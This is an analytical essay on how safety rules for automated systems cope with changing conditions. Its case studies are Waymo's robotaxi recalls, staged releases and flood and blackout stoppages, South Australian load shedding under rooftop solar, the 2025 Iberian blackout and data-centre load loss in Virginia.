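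Tests on recorded drives can also miss a fault simply because they contain too few examples. If a new version wrongly passes one stopped bus in 1,000, a test with 100 buses has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. The test would need about 3,000 buses for a 95% chance of catching at least one violation. Old recordings also show how other road users reacted to the old version, so they may not contain the situations that the new version creates. Waymo's recall report does not describe the tests that the August release passed, so it is unclear which of these problems applied.

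Defenders of checked revisions can reply that a better check would have caught the fault. Each new version should have to meet every known constraint separately, whatever its average performance, and engineers should test features in combination as well as singly. An FDA plan already has to cover how one modification affects another. The reply is strong in the school-bus case because the traffic code includes the duty to stop for a school bus. It is weaker for constraints that the old version happened to meet but nobody had written down.

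### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

Since no test catches everything, operators usually install a new version on a small part of the fleet first. Suppose a fleet meets 5,000 stopped buses a week, and the new version wrongly passes one in 1,000. The next table compares releases of different sizes. The last column is based on the operator needing eight weeks to diagnose and repair the fault, the time Waymo took from the first known event to the end of the rollout.

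| Share of fleet with new version | Time for a 95% chance of at least one violation | Expected violations in the next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 days | 40 |
| 20% | 3 weeks | 8 |
| 5% | 12 weeks | 2 |
| 1% | 60 weeks | 0.4 |

A small first stage greatly reduces harm during the repair, but takes much longer to reveal a rare fault. Waymo's August release took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet, and the first violation the company knows of came after that. If a small number of cars had the release before then, they may not have met enough school buses to reveal the problem. Staging also slows repairs. Waymo's last linked citation came on 14 November, nine days after the fix began to spread and three days before it reached the last cars.

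Field monitoring should find what the tests miss, and here it did, though slowly. Waymo's monitoring recorded the 22 September event, and its engineers identified the cause in October. But a company's own monitoring can contain the same errors as the system it monitors. If a remote assistant has told the car that a bus has no active signals, the car's log may not count the pass as a violation. Austin's 519 school buses carry their own cameras, which gave the district an independent count, but few other hazards are recorded this way.

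Once monitoring has found a fault, the operator can go back to the previous version. This may be the fastest repair, because that version already exists and has a record in service. Waymo wrote a fix instead and did not explain why in its recall report. The August release may have contained other safety improvements that a rollback would have removed.

A rollback is also less useful when conditions have changed. The old version met its constraints under the old conditions, but it may no longer be safe if the company has since opened new routes or traffic has grown denser. In the brain-scan example, going back to last year's program would help little if the hospital had since bought a scanner whose images only the new version can read.

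Regulators also have to keep up with these changes. A traditional recall assumes one defect and one remedy, but a software company may revise the same behaviour many times. Waymo favours further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires*. Requiring a new filing for every update could discourage small repairs, but without those filings, outsiders may not learn that the company has replaced a remedy that fell short.

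Careful checks also take time, and conditions keep changing in the meantime. In the earlier example of steady drift, an operator who refitted the policy every week needed a margin of 1.7 points. If each revision took eight weeks, the same bound would require a margin of almost 14 points. An operator without that margin would have to narrow the declared scope until the new version was ready.

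## Whether the range of grid conditions can be known in advance

Worst-case design protects a system only against conditions that its designers have listed. Grid planners have missed some, even though engineers have studied the grid's physics for more than a century and the N-1 rule already requires them to plan for the loss of any single component. Rooftop solar panels in South Australia, a voltage rise in Spain and data centres in Virginia have each taken a grid outside the range its planners had prepared for. Such gaps are dangerous because a disturbance can black out a whole country in under two minutes, too fast for staff to improvise a response.

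### Frequency, voltage and load shedding

Operators have to keep frequency and voltage within limits. Frequency is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, 50 in Europe and Australia and 60 in North America. It is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid. It falls when customers use more power than the generators supply, because the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation, which slows them. Voltage differs from place to place, so operators control it locally.

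A protective relay measures frequency, voltage or current and opens a switch if the reading stays beyond a preset threshold for a preset time. Most relays protect equipment, for example by disconnecting a solar plant before high voltage damages it, but load-shedding relays protect the grid as a whole. The ones described earlier respond to low voltage, but many respond to low frequency. In continental Europe, low-frequency relays start disconnecting demand at 49 Hz and continue in stages, and should have disconnected nearly half of it by 48 Hz.

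The stages have to be automatic because frequency falls so fast. Just after a grid loses some of its supply, the frequency falls by about

50 × P/(2E) Hz per second,

where P is the missing power in megawatts and E is the energy stored in the rotating machines, in megawatt-seconds. If P is 500 and E is 5,000, the frequency falls by 2.5 Hz per second and reaches 49 Hz in 0.4 seconds. Engineers therefore choose in advance which feeders, the lines that carry power to a district, each stage will disconnect. They may not revisit the choice for years.

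### Rooftop solar and a fixed shedding plan

Suppose one stage disconnects feeders whose customers use 500 MW, and the grid suddenly loses 500 MW of supply. At night, the stage restores the balance exactly. During the day, the customers' solar panels provide part of their power. Disconnecting the feeders also disconnects the panels, so the stage offsets less than 500 MW of the lost supply.

| Output of the feeders' panels (MW) | Relief from disconnecting them (MW) | Shortage that remains (MW) |
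|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 400 | 100 | 400 |
| 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 600 | −100 | 600 |

In the last row, the feeders are supplying 100 MW to the rest of the grid, so disconnecting them deepens the shortage. The frequency keeps falling and triggers the next stage, which may deepen it further. This can happen even when every relay works as designed, because the relays measure frequency but not the direction of power flow, so they disconnect feeders that are supplying power as well as those drawing it.

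South Australia has come closer to this situation than almost any other large grid. Lindley's *Operation of the South Australian Power System* (2023) puts the state's average demand at about 1,500 MW and the capacity of its small, mostly rooftop solar systems at 2,300 MW. Demand on the grid peaks at about 3,000 MW but can fall to about 100 MW. The state relies on a main link to neighbouring Victoria. If that link trips while South Australia is importing power, load shedding is the main defence against a blackout, according to ESIG's *Distributed PV Integration*. The state had separated unexpectedly from the rest of the grid about once every two years over the previous decade.

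The Australian Energy Market Operator, AEMO, studied the problem before it caused such a blackout. In a July briefing, AEMO (2020) listed three ways solar panels undermine load shedding: they reduce the demand left to shed, they can reverse the flow on a feeder, and they may trip during the disturbance. If 100 MW of panels trip along with a 500 MW link, the shortage is 600 MW before the first stage of load shedding acts. AEMO's *Minimum Operational Demand Thresholds in South Australia Review* introduced new computer models of how customers' equipment and panels behave in a disturbance. It warned that demand on the state's grid could reach zero within one to three years. Demand has been below zero for a total of 112 hours since the start of 2025, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Grid security trumps battery storage economics as AEMO directs Torrens Island operations*.

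One remedy is to add the direction of power flow as an input to the rule. A standard from South Australia's Office of the Technical Regulator requires relays to measure this direction at least once every five minutes and to disconnect a circuit only if it is drawing power. Engineers call this dynamic arming. In the last row of the table, suppose some of the feeders draw a total of 150 MW while the others export 250 MW. Disconnecting only the first group provides 150 MW of relief, whereas the old plan made the shortage 100 MW worse.

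But 150 MW is still far less than the 500 MW available at night. More selective relays could recover some of the difference, since even an exporting feeder serves many houses without panels. AEMO's *Adapting and managing Under Frequency Load Shedding at times of low demand* describes options for Victoria that range from blocking whole substations to blocking individual customers through their smart meters. ESIG's other remedies are to add more customers to the scheme and to limit imports when there is too little demand to shed. For example, if the scheme can provide only 150 MW of relief at midday and batteries another 100 MW, the grid can survive losing the link if imports are capped at 250 MW. The cap is designed for the worst case, but it is recalculated as solar output changes during the day.

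Operators can also switch off solar panels. On a mild Sunday in March 2021, the authorities remotely switched off 67 MW of solar power in South Australia, including more than 10,000 rooftop systems, as pv magazine's *South Australian rooftop solar switched off in search for stability* (2021) reports. This raised grid demand, which had fallen close to a record low. In December 2024, AEMO asked for a similar ability to switch off solar in emergencies across all of Australia's eastern grid, according to PV Tech's *AEMO calls for ‘emergency backstop’ on Australia’s NEM* (2024).

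The original designers of these schemes probably could not have foreseen solar panels on millions of homes, but they did not need to. The panels spread over many years, anyone could count them, and their effect on load shedding can be calculated by subtracting their output from the load. South Australia's old rule left out a foreseeable condition, which developed slowly enough to give AEMO time to revise the rule. Even so, the remedies have taken time. Three years after the briefing, AEMO's *Separation leading to under-frequency in South Australia* (2023) was still examining how growing solar output weakened the scheme.

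### Why falling solar output can raise the voltage

The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal began with a voltage problem, and voltage depends mainly on reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, coils and capacitors take in energy and give it back twice in every cycle. Reactive power measures this exchange, in MVAr. By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage nearby, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that reactive power cannot travel far without large voltage differences along its path. A plant in northern Spain therefore does little to control the voltage in the south.

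Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they kept their reactive power in constant proportion to their output. For a plant that absorbs reactive power, the amount is

Q = P × tan(arccos(pf)),

where P is the plant's output and pf its power factor. At a power factor of 0.98, the plant absorbs about 0.2 MVAr for each megawatt it generates. A group of plants generating 500 MW absorbs about 100 MVAr. If their output falls by half, so does their absorption, and the voltage rises even if it was already too high. A plant in voltage-control mode does the opposite, absorbing more as the voltage rises. Its policy has voltage as an input, and the fixed power factor rule does not.

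Transmission lines add to the effect. A line's wires act as both a capacitor, which produces reactive power, and a coil, which absorbs it. Production depends on the voltage and stays roughly constant, while absorption grows with the square of the current. Suppose a line produces 60 MVAr and absorbs 80 MVAr. If the current halves, absorption falls to 20 MVAr, and the line goes from absorbing a net 20 MVAr to producing a net 40 MVAr. So when solar plants in the south-west of Spain send less power to the rest of the country, the grid loses absorption from both the plants and the lines.

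### The blackout of 28 April 2025

At noon that day, wind and sun supplied about 70% of Spain's electricity. Only ten conventional power stations were controlling the voltage, and few of them were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants were. Another station had been due to help but was out of service after a fire, and its replacement did not connect in time.

Two bouts of oscillation came first. From 12:03 to 12:08, voltage and power swung 0.63 times a second, driven by the electronic controls of a plant in southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22, Iberian generators swung against those in eastern Europe about once every five seconds. Operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France. They also disconnected some reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped too low during the swings. These measures left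 the lines carrying less current and raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* notes that by 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and the voltage had settled below 420 kV, on a grid designed for 400 kV.

The table shows what followed, according to the panel of 49 experts that investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

| Time | Event | Size (MW) |
|---|---|---|
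| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduced their output | 500 |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar units cut output or disconnected | 208 |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Net demand on local networks rose, partly because rooftop panels tripped | 317 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped and cut off wind and solar plants | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz tripped | 727 |
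| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces tripped | 928 |
| 12:33:19–12:33:22 | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding began | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnected, and the collapse was complete | |

The first reduction was ordinary, since plants often change their output when market schedules change. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that it removed about 100 MVAr of absorption if the large plants ran at a power factor of 0.98. The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 MVAr, so their trip instantly removed more absorption than the large plants had removed in 48 seconds. Each further trip raised the voltage for the remaining plants, until more than 50 million people had no power. Restoring power took about 12 hours in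 Portugal and 16 in Spain.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the blackout to several interacting factors. Renewable plants did not respond to voltage. Some conventional plants were supposed to respond but absorbed less reactive power than the operator required, and the rules did not penalise them for it. About 42% of the reactor capacity was not connected at 12:32, and staff had to switch reactors by hand. Spain also allowed its main grid to reach 435 kV (Portugal's limit was 420 kV), but plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, so an operator could be within the limit with almost no margin before plants began to trip.

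Many plants tripped even earlier. The main grid near Granada was at 417.9 kV when the transformer there disconnected, well within the Spanish limit. Relays often measure the voltage inside a plant or on the lower-voltage side of a transformer, where it can be too high while the main grid voltage is normal. The panel also found plants whose trip settings were below the required level, and some that disconnected at once, without a delay to let a brief spike pass.

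In its simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but Spain's grid would still have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe's even with much more inertia, the rotating mass that slows a fall in frequency. Damian Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, called the event "a perfect storm of multiple factors" (Euronews, 2026).

### Load shedding in a voltage-driven collapse

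Spain's load-shedding relays responded correctly to the falling frequency, but by then the frequency was falling because plants were tripping on high voltage. Disconnecting customers restored some of the balance between supply and demand. It also raised the voltage further, because it reduced the current in the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power. Suppose one stage of load shedding disconnects customers who use 500 MW and absorb 150 MVAr. This makes up for the loss of a 500 MW plant, but it adds almost as much to the reactive surplus as the Granada trip did.

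Bialek reports that blocking load shedding would not have prevented the blackout, because the collapse had gone too far by the time the first stage acted. A faster frequency controller such as AdapSafe would not have removed the cause either. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), maintains that its defence systems worked as planned but could not contain an incident of this kind. On that account, the safety policy met its specification, but grid conditions went outside the range it was designed for.

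### Whether anyone could have foreseen the voltage rise

There is a serious case that nobody could have foreseen the conditions that led to the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E calls it the first of its kind, and Modern Power Systems reports the panel's statement that no earlier blackout in Europe had involved cascading voltage rises. Bialek adds that researchers had concentrated on low voltage, which they saw as the main danger. Calculations that morning showed that the grid met the N-1 rule, according to Digital Substation. The event was also too fast for the official scale for grid incidents, which counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The voltage was more than 10% too high for only 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report reprinted by gruizlegal (2026) in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)*.

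The opposing case starts with the plants. EPRI (2025), a research institute for the power industry, points out that Spanish rules had for many years required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control, but the operator did not use this capability. According to an English copy of a report by Red Eléctrica, these plants' absorption depends on their output and not on the voltage, so the operator worked out each day how many conventional plants it needed for voltage control. On the day of the blackout, the number of large conventional units able to provide it was the lowest in recent years, according to EPRI. pv magazine reports that the Spanish minister responsible for energy said there had been instability since nine that morning.

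Portugal was also sunny and its grid also had a large share of renewable power, but its wind and solar plants above 1 MW helped to control the voltage. No Portuguese generator tripped until 12:33:18, when the collapse in Spain was already under way. The two grids differ in other ways, including Portugal's stricter voltage limit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of one rule, but it does show that a neighbouring operator had found a workable way to handle similar conditions.

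*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, concludes that the conditions "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". It adds that the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, had noticed the gap in the rules and was waiting for the regulator, the CNMC, to approve a change. But the CNMC's energy director has said that Red Eléctrica did not warn the regulator of any voltage-control problem before the blackout, according to El Español's *La CNMC abre la puerta a que el nuevo servicio de control* (2026). Both statements could be true, since an operator can propose a new rule without warning of an immediate danger. The operator and the regulator both have a reason to defend themselves, and in April 2026 the CNMC opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and several power companies.

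Albustami and Taha distinguish the path of the event from its mechanism. They think the minute-by-minute path, with its two oscillations, countermeasures and early trips, would have been hard to predict. But the mechanism, in which plants trip on high voltage and raise the voltage for others, followed from weaknesses that were visible beforehand. Worst-case design depends on knowing the mechanism. A voltage rule has to cover a sudden loss of absorption whichever plant causes it, just as the braking rule for the wet road has to cover an obstacle 50 m ahead however it got there.

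Albustami and Taha tested whether an operator could have detected the danger of the Spanish blackout in time. For each possible event, their method calculates whether the voltage at any plant's relay would reach its trip setting before the controls could respond. In a simulated grid with 2,000 nodes, set up to resemble Spain before the blackout, the method flagged the fall in renewable output that started the cascade. It also flagged 45 of the 73 other events on its list, so it would have warned operators that the grid was generally fragile without singling out this event. That warning could still have led them to start more conventional plants. The test is weaker evidence that the blackout could have been foreseen, because Albustami and Taha designed it afterward and knew which mechanism to look for.

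Their other results show that an operator would have needed measurements from the relays. In four other simulated grids, these measurements allowed the method to rule out further trips after 110 of 185 events. With measurements from the main grid alone, it had too little data to reach a conclusion about 98% of the plants. This is consistent with the Granada trip, where an engineer who relied on the main-grid reading of 417.9 kV and the official limit of 435 kV would have seen a margin of about 17 kV that did not exist.

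The blackout therefore resulted mostly from a foreseeable condition that the rules did not cover. Engineers knew that renewable plants did not respond to voltage, that staff switched the reactors by hand, and that both could matter on a sunny day with light demand. They did not know how little margin the plants' own relays had left. They could have found out, but only by collecting settings and measurements from hundreds of plants before anything had gone wrong.

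### What Spain has changed

The CNMC approved a new version of the voltage-control procedure in June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout, according to PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* (2025). It allows renewable plants to adjust their reactive power when the operator instructs them to. By January 2026, 335 plants had applied and 42 had passed the technical tests, according to El Español. The real-time service did not begin until 17 March 2026, with more than 50 plants, according to pv magazine's *Spain enables 50-plus renewable plants for real-time voltage control* (2026).

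In July 2026, the CNMC raised the payments and added a simpler service in which plants without the equipment to receive real-time instructions follow a fixed target for voltage or reactive power. Any plant of at least 1 MW can take part, and the regulator expects variable costs of about €145 million a year if some 70 GW of capacity joins the real-time service, according to El Español's *CNMC modifica procedimientos de operación para incentivar que las renovables participen* (2026). By the end of October, plants with a combined capacity of 15 GW had qualified, up 5 GW in three months. Acosta (2026), in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables*, puts this at 46% of eligible capacity.

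While it waited, Red Eléctrica ran the grid in what it calls reinforced mode, a worst-case measure that keeps more gas-fired plants online to control the voltage. Economía Digital's *El mecanismo antiapagón de Red Eléctrica le cuesta 120 millones* (2026) puts the cost to wind and solar companies at €120 million. As more renewable plants have qualified for voltage control, the operator has needed gas plants less often, so better information and control have begun to replace some of the safety margin.

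The changes remain incomplete. Participation in the real-time service is voluntary, although in January the CNMC asked Red Eléctrica to study the effects of making it compulsory. The expert panel recommended automatic switching of reactors, a Spanish voltage limit of 420 kV, and checks of every plant's protection settings, but it cannot enforce its recommendations. It also called for load-shedding schemes that respond to fast voltage changes and avoid disconnecting feeders that are exporting solar power. South Australia had identified the problem of disconnecting such feeders in 2020. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the CNMC warned in October 2026 that nobody had ever fully tested the process for restoring power after a blackout.

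### Data centres that disconnected together

According to RTO Insider's *NERC Report Highlights Data Center Load Loss Issues* (2025), the grid in Northern Virginia lost about 1,500 MW of demand on the evening of 10 July 2024, all of it from data centres. Planners have traditionally worried about losing generators rather than demand. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, investigated the incident.

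The incident began when a lightning arrester, which diverts surges to the ground, failed on a 230 kV line. Relays disconnected the line within a fraction of a second, as they should, then reconnected it automatically because most faults on overhead lines disappear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect caused another brief dip in voltage. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports six dips in 82 seconds.

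A data centre protects its servers with batteries that take over when the grid's voltage dips. After a single dip, the centre normally returns to grid power within seconds. But many centres also use what Bauer (2025), in slides for NERC, calls "3 strikes you're out" logic. After three dips within a minute, their equipment switches to backup power and stays there until staff reconnect it to the grid by hand.

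The timing of the reconnection attempts therefore mattered as much as the fault. If the six dips were evenly spaced, they came about 16 seconds apart, and the third came about 33 seconds after the first. If each dip had come 31 seconds after the previous one, no minute would have contained three dips, and the counters would never have reached their limit. This is why Bauer (2025), in another presentation, advises grid companies to consider sensitive loads when they set up automatic reconnection.

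A counter that moves a data centre onto its own generators after three dips is sensible for one centre, which loses little by running on them for an hour, but dangerous when many neighbours use the same setting. Suppose 30 centres use 50 MW each. All of them return to the grid after each of the first two dips, but they all leave after the third, and the grid loses 1,500 MW of demand. If half the counters had a limit of seven, six dips would remove only 750 MW. Testing a single centre would not reveal this problem, just as testing a single Waymo car would not have revealed the problem in the San Francisco blackout, when the cars all called for help.

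When so much demand disappears, the frequency rises because generators are supplying more than customers use, and the voltage rises because the lines carry less current. This voltage effect also contributed to the Spanish collapse. In Virginia, operators brought the voltage down by disconnecting capacitors, and there was no blackout.

NERC's findings support the view that the event was a surprise. According to a summary by NS Energy, grid operators had not anticipated it, and the grid had never lost so much load at once after a fault. The private companies that owned the counters also had no duty to report their settings. However, the manufacturers and owners of the equipment could have explained those settings, and the growth of data centres in Virginia was publicly known. Anyone who knew about both the settings and the growth could have foreseen the condition, but grid planners did not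 know about both.

That excuse did not last, because a similar event on 17 February 2025 again removed about 1,500 MW, and on 22 July 2026 the same region lost about 3,000 MW, the largest such loss so far. PJM, which operates the grid there, reports that the 2026 fault was an ordinary one that the relays cleared normally. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said the data centres were "too sensitive" and disconnected too early. Power Magazine describes the 2026 event as a larger repeat of the same failure mode.

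After the first event, NERC advised grid companies to demand models of how large loads respond to disturbances and to study how much load a fault could remove. It set up a task force on large loads and asked whether their owners should have to register with it, which would bring them under its standards. In September 2025 it issued an alert with further recommendations. A second review, which NERC (2026) announced in January, found similar behaviour at cryptocurrency mines. But recommendations to grid companies do not change the settings inside a data centre, and the loss still doubled.

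Planners could require the grid to survive the sudden loss of a given amount of load, whether a counter, a software fault or a storm caused it. They would then not have to predict every cause, and the rule would have covered the 2024 event even if nobody had known about the counters. But the amount is hard to choose. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand nine minutes after the 2026 event, well within the 30 minutes that NERC allows, so it still had some margin at 3,000 MW. However, a limit set 50% above the 2024 loss, at 2,250 MW, would have been too low two years later. If the largest possible loss kept doubling every two years, a 50% margin would last about 14 months. Three events are too few to establish such a trend, but planners who choose a fixed amount would have to check it against new data centres at least once a year.

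## Whether detection and human backup keep pace on the road

Unlike a grid operator, a robotaxi company can stop its service when conditions become dangerous. A declared scope can therefore protect people on the road, but only if the cars or the company detect that conditions are outside it and the cars can then stop safely or get help. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo had trouble with one or both of these steps during a power failure, several floods and a series of freeway closures.

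### The power failure of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday afternoon, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. By the next morning, power had returned to 110,000 customers but not to another 21,000, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo (2026) gave the most detailed account of what the robotaxis did in answers it filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state.

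Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes also asks remote assistance for confirmation and waits at the intersection for the answer. Signals began to go dark at about noon, and for the next five hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. Waymo started recalling some cars at about 3 pm, but only because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed, which left some cars stopped at dark intersections. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park its cars or call them back.

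The filing does not explain why the trouble began at 5 p.m. The sun had set shortly before, so darkness may have made the intersections harder for the cars to assess. Traffic may also have become more chaotic. Whatever the cause, the five quiet hours beforehand were poor evidence that the backup would keep working.

The 829 Waymo vehicles that spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm had 1,593 stoppages, nearly two per vehicle. The commission defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The total includes cars held up by congestion, other drivers or an ordinary merge, so the dark signals did not cause all of the stoppages. Waymo also says it cannot always tell whether a car needed the help. In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the car in the rest, at most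 63 cases. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers moved themselves.

This total counts a two-minute stop the same as a 40-minute one. The commission asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo's answer gives no durations, so nobody outside the company can work out how much road the cars blocked, or for how long.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published after the outage, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, the cars would have made more than four crossings for each stop, and the true ratio must be higher. The driving rule therefore seems to have worked most of the time. The weak point was the request for confirmation, which Waymo had introduced as a precaution during its early deployment. These requests had been adequate in smaller outages, but Waymo kept them as the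 fleet grew. After December, the company said it was revising them to suit its current scale.

### How a queue of requests grows

A blackout can overload remote assistance, as the earlier example of five staff and 1,000 cars showed. A second example, also with invented numbers, shows how waiting time grows. Eight people who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 960 an hour, or 16 a minute. On a normal day, 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours, which makes 400 requests an hour. If requests are independent, more than eight arrive in fewer than 1% of half-minutes, so a car rarely has to wait.

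Then a blackout raises the rate to 1,920 requests an hour, or 32 a minute, and the staff fall behind by 16 every minute. After ten minutes, 160 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait ten minutes. Even if demand returned to normal at that moment, the staff would need about 17 minutes to clear the queue.

The queue eventually levels off, because a waiting car makes no new requests. At these rates, each moving car sends a request once every 25 minutes, so 400 moving cars produce the 16 requests a minute that the staff can answer. The other 400 cars each stand still for about 25 minutes.

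Eight people were enough on normal days because the cars needed help at different times. When requests are independent, they spread out over time, and demand is steadier in a larger fleet relative to its size. A fleet of 8,000 cars, ten times as many, would therefore need only about six times the staff, or 48 people, for the same quality of service. In a blackout, the cars all need help for the same reason, so their requests arrive together. If every car asks once at the same moment, the last car waits 50 minutes in the small fleet and 83 minutes in the large one. A company that staffs efficiently for ordinary days thus becomes more vulnerable to a shared event as it grows.

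The order in which staff answer requests for help also matters. The legal scholar Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that photographs of the outage show some robotaxis blocking others. If five cars stand in a line and staff answer the third one first, nothing moves. Smith suspects that companies in this industry are bad at sorting requests that exceed their capacity, and that treating each car as independent makes such jams harder to clear. He calls this speculation, and Waymo has confirmed the backlog but not the reason for it.

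Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had earlier called for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed remote assistants, so the overload was foreseeable in general terms. Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for an answer belongs at Level 4, which requires a safe stop. If cars pulled out of the way before waiting, a longer queue for remote assistance would inconvenience riders without endangering other people.

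Customer support, the human backup for passengers, was overloaded too. One rider told Fortune that he spent about three minutes trying to reach support from a stationary car, then got out and walked home.

Other operators' fleets can also stop all at once. In April 2026, at least a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in one city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Semafor gives no cause, but the cars probably shared a fault, such as a failed network connection or a software error, because a hundred cars are very unlikely to break down separately at the same time.

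### What Waymo changed after the outage

By the end of January, Waymo had an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The company could also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and ask for confirmation less often.

The alert addresses the 55 minutes that passed between the surge and the suspension. In the queue example, a company that reacted after five minutes would have 80 cars waiting instead of several hundred. Marking the region does more, because it removes most of the requests instead of answering them sooner, but it also removes the check by staff. If staff had been correcting one mistaken crossing in every 1,000, 7,000 crossings without them would include about seven uncorrected mistakes. Waymo's answer to the commission does not give the rate at which staff overrule the cars, so the size of this risk is unknown.

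California has given officials a way to act without waiting for the company to notice a problem. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that operators must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. These officials can also mark out an area electronically, and the operator then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. San Francisco could have used this power to close the blacked-out district to robotaxis on the afternoon of the outage, but it would have had to act early, because a car already boxed in at an intersection can't leave in two minutes.

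### Floods that arrived before the warning

In the outage, the cars recognised the unusual condition but the backup failed. In the floods of 2026, detection worked, at least roughly, and the first fault was in the rule for what to do next. On 20 April, a flood carried an empty Waymo into a San Antonio creek. The car had detected water that it might not be able to cross but only slowed down, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). There had been a warning about two weeks earlier, when another empty Waymo became stuck in floodwater in the city, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026) reports.

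Waymo restricted its operations the same day, using weather-based controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. On 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) described the permanent repair as still under development and required Waymo to file an amended report once the repair was ready.

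The restriction relied on forecasts, rather than the car, to detect flooding. On 20 May, a storm over Atlanta flooded streets before the National Weather Service had issued a flash-flood advisory. Journalist Rachael Knudsen was riding in a Waymo at the time, and her 20-minute trip took two and a half hours. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), her car first got stuck when it pulled into a flooded car park for safety, and a member of staff had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. It then got stuck under a bridge, in the lane with the deeper water, and staff had to reverse it out again.

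Human backup worked on this trip, but slowly. The app at first estimated 54 minutes for roadside help, and a taxi with a human driver arrived in about 20 minutes. Elsewhere in the city, an empty Waymo stood in floodwater for about an hour before staff recovered it, according to Quartz (2026). Waymo said "a handful" of other cars in Atlanta were affected.

Waymo monitors official alerts, forecasts and live weather, but none of these would help if a burst water main flooded a road on a dry day. The Atlanta newspaper asked how a car would respond to that, and Waymo did not answer. Without a forecast, a car has to judge the water from its own sensors, which is difficult because the surface can hide the water's depth, a stalled car or missing pavement.

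After the Atlanta storm, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). In Dallas and Houston, the company acted on a forecast, before anything had gone wrong. By October, Waymo was saying that the flood problem was fixed, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

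### The November storms in San Francisco

On 18 November, San Francisco had 58.7 mm of rain, the most for that date since 1918. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had followed the storm for hours and already taken some cars off the road. But it suspended the service only after 11 am, and the mayor counted at least five cars stuck in flooded streets. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) also reports the suspension.

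Most of these cars seem to have made the opposite error from the car in San Antonio. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes videos of one standing in a flooded crosswalk while other drivers went around it, and another idling in the road with its rider still inside. Stopping is safer than driving into a creek, but a car that stops in a traffic lane still depends on someone to move it. One passenger told the San Francisco Chronicle that staff tried for half an hour before they could steer her car remotely into the right-hand lane.

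Five days later, Waymo suspended service at 4 am on 23 November, before the storms and unusually high tides forecast for that week. The city and the company had discussed the forecast for several days, according to the mayor, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. Waymo had paused early once before in the Bay Area, in response to a flash-flood warning at Christmas 2025, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

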